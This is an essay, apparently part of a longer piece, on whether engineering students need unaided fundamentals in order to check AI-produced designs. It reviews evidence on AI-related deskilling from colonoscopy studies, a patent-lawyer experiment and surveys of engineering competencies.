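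If AI becomes better than engineers at checking designs, engineers will need less of this knowledge for routine designs. Someone will still have to test the AI's accuracy by comparing its results with load tests, measurements or cases whose answers people have established independently. This takes skill but may not require many people.

### Can a novice supervise work she has never done?

People can supervise some kinds of work they have never done. Many structural engineers who oversee welding on building sites have never welded a structural joint. They specify the weld, then rely on inspections and test results, but they need to know how welds fail. Ines could supervise an agent in much the same way if she had reliable tests for its designs.

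This works for welding because somebody involved, usually the inspector, knows the work in detail. It is harder to see where such people will come from if AI takes over the jobs in which they used to learn. Law firms already face this problem. One interviewee told Fortune (2025) that junior lawyers used to spend days researching and writing memos, but now they check AI drafts that are mostly better and take a fraction of the time. He also said that the most senior lawyers often get the most value from AI because they have the expertise to direct it. *Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) argues that lawyers develop judgment by writing a draft, having a senior colleague mark it up and revising it. Junior lawyers who only check drafts lose some of that practice.

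The profession therefore needs a supply of people who understand the work, even if most engineers rarely use that understanding. A university can't tell in first year which students those will be, so it has a reason to teach all of them the fundamentals. That reason would weaken if AI checkers proved so dependable that nobody needed to audit them, but even then the profession would be taking a risk by giving up the ability to audit them.

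### Do people lose a skill they already have?

The best-known evidence of erosion comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. These doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without it.

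According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

But nobody randomised the use of AI, so differences between the patients, the seasons or other changes at the centres could explain some or all of the drop. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* notes that detection fell even though the later patients and procedures should have favoured higher rates. This makes patient differences a less likely explanation but does not rule out the others.

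A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

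| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. Neither group was clearly better or worse after using AI than before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times their earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish ratio, adjusted for other factors, was 0.69, which is below that interval, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway.

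Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss may therefore fade once people go back to working without AI. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on AI enough to lose any skill, since it did not help them and some doctors found its alerts disturbing. The less experienced doctors' results are also hard to interpret, because they had about 17 months of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

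For engineers, these studies are most relevant to inspection, such as looking for cracks in photographs of a bridge. The software the doctors used only points at things on a screen and doesn't produce a design or an explanation. Spotting a polyp also depends on constant attention, which may slip faster than an understanding of bending moments. All the doctors had done at least 100 examinations before they used AI, so the studies are weak evidence about students who have not yet learned the skill.

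### Patent lawyers with and without experience

Patent drafting is closer to design work. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, the economist David Autor and six Google employees (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. A randomly chosen two-thirds received an AI drafting assistant. Lawyers from an independent firm marked the work without knowing who had used AI.

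Nordqvist reports that drafts written with the assistant were 0.34 SD better after ten days and 0.38 SD better after 90 days. Junior lawyers, with less than seven years in practice, gained the most. On day 90, everyone also reviewed a patent application without AI. On this task, senior lawyers who had used the assistant did 0.45 SD better than seniors who hadn't, but juniors showed no average gain, according to the Korean summary *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). Autor and his co-author Tanya Rodchenko add in Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* that juniors who had used the assistant got more strong scores and more weak ones.

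Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*). He thought only lawyers who already had a good mental model of the work could use AI to improve their own skills.

That is plausible, but the result for juniors is very uncertain. Only 24 of them did the unaided review, 17 who had earlier access to the assistant and 7 who did not. With groups that small, chance typically shifts the difference by about 0.45 SD, which is as large as the seniors' gain. The juniors may have learned nothing extra, or they may have gained as much as the seniors without the experiment detecting it. They did not get worse on average, so the result is not evidence that the assistant eroded their skills.

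There are other reasons for caution. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed everything. Google supplied the tool, ran the study and paid for it, and the firms draft patents for Google. The plan that Autor (2025) preregistered in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* also included training the AI group to use the tool, so some of the seniors' gain may have come from the training.

Contractor and Reyes cite a more hopeful experiment by Cruces and colleagues (2026). Less educated adults kept some of their gains from AI when they later did a task without it, so inexperience doesn't always prevent people from learning with AI.

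Reviewing a patent is much like reviewing a structural design, because in both the reviewer has to find what is missing or wrong in a document that looks finished. The experiment is therefore some evidence that experienced engineers can become better reviewers while using AI daily. It is weaker evidence about students, because even the junior lawyers were qualified professionals.

### What the profession asks for

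Feyijimi and Johnson's *Reimagining Engineering Competencies in the Generative AI Era* reports a survey of final-year mechanical engineering students at an American university in autumn 2024. The students rated how important 36 kinds of knowledge, skill and ability were for success in an engineering career, from 1 to 5. Communication and critical thinking were both rated near the top, averaging 4.79 and 4.77 in the abstract but 4.89 and 4.90 in the results section. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of respondents, giving both 80 and 86.

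The paper's conclusion that AI is moving engineering away from technical work and towards human skills doesn't follow from the students' ratings. The students rated what matters in an engineering career, not what AI had changed, and might well have given the same answers in 2019. They didn't dismiss technical knowledge either. Applied knowledge of the core engineering sciences averaged 4.59, almost the same as the ability to use modern tools, at 4.58.

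Employers might rank these skills differently, and Feyijimi and Johnson recommend asking them. Internships give a partial picture of what workplaces need. El Helbawy and Bogatin found that interns used AI heavily and did most of their learning by verifying its output. Typical problems with the output were hidden assumptions and answers that did not fit the context. El Helbawy and Bogatin also drew on conversations with internship supervisors and industry mentors.

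Professional bodies have mostly avoided saying whether engineers need to be able to work without AI. ABET lets each programme decide how to handle AI. The International Engineering Alliance calls for analysis from first principles, which suggests that graduates need some understanding of their own, but not that they have to show it without AI.

In March 2025, the magazine of Engineering New Zealand, the country's professional body for engineers, published a more direct answer by two academics, Daniel van der Walt and David Dempsey. They suggest that engineers may need to move from creating content to verifying it, and they encourage more skilful use of AI. But they also tell engineers to "never hand over your engineering competence, either by accident or on purpose". This is their advice, not a formal policy of Engineering New Zealand.

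### Fundamentals first, AI afterwards

One compromise is to have students master the fundamentals without AI and then teach them to work with it. The fundamentals would be whatever they need to check answers independently, such as balancing forces, estimating a bending moment and noticing an answer that is ten times too large. Ines might have to design eight out of ten simple beams correctly in a supervised room, including the sag check. After that she could use AI for beams in her projects while still practising columns alone. If the course went topic by topic, she wouldn't have to wait a year or more to learn to use AI.

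None of the studies discussed here has tested this order across a degree, or even two consecutive courses. The patent experiment is consistent with it, since the lawyers with the most experience before AI seemed to gain the most from it. But the experiment didn't randomly assign seniority, so other differences between the lawyers could explain the result, and seven years in practice is much longer than a first-year mechanics course.

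Experiments on shorter tasks do not consistently favour working alone first. In the Berlin textbook experiment, making students read for ten minutes before using an AI tutor did not improve their results. Midwest Frontier AI describes a randomised trial of about 100 second- and third-year law students at the University of Minnesota, in which one group could use AI from the start and the other only as a final editor. The students who used AI early did better later without it, a result that Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, discusses in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. These students had already completed at least a year of law school, however, so the trial tested when to use AI within a piece of work rather than whether to learn the basics first.

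A department could test whether students should learn fundamentals before using AI by randomly assigning first-year students to learn mechanics for a term either with or without AI. In the second term, both groups would learn to design with AI, then take an unaided exam and review a set of AI-generated designs with AI available. If the students who started without AI did better only on the exam, teaching fundamentals first would have preserved a skill without making them better at supervising AI. If they also found more faults in the designs, the case for teaching fundamentals first would be much stronger.

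The Polish study suggests that unaided skill can decline while people use AI regularly, so passing a beam test in first year does not guarantee that Ines will still be able to check a beam when she graduates. As a further precaution, she could take a short unaided test in her final year.
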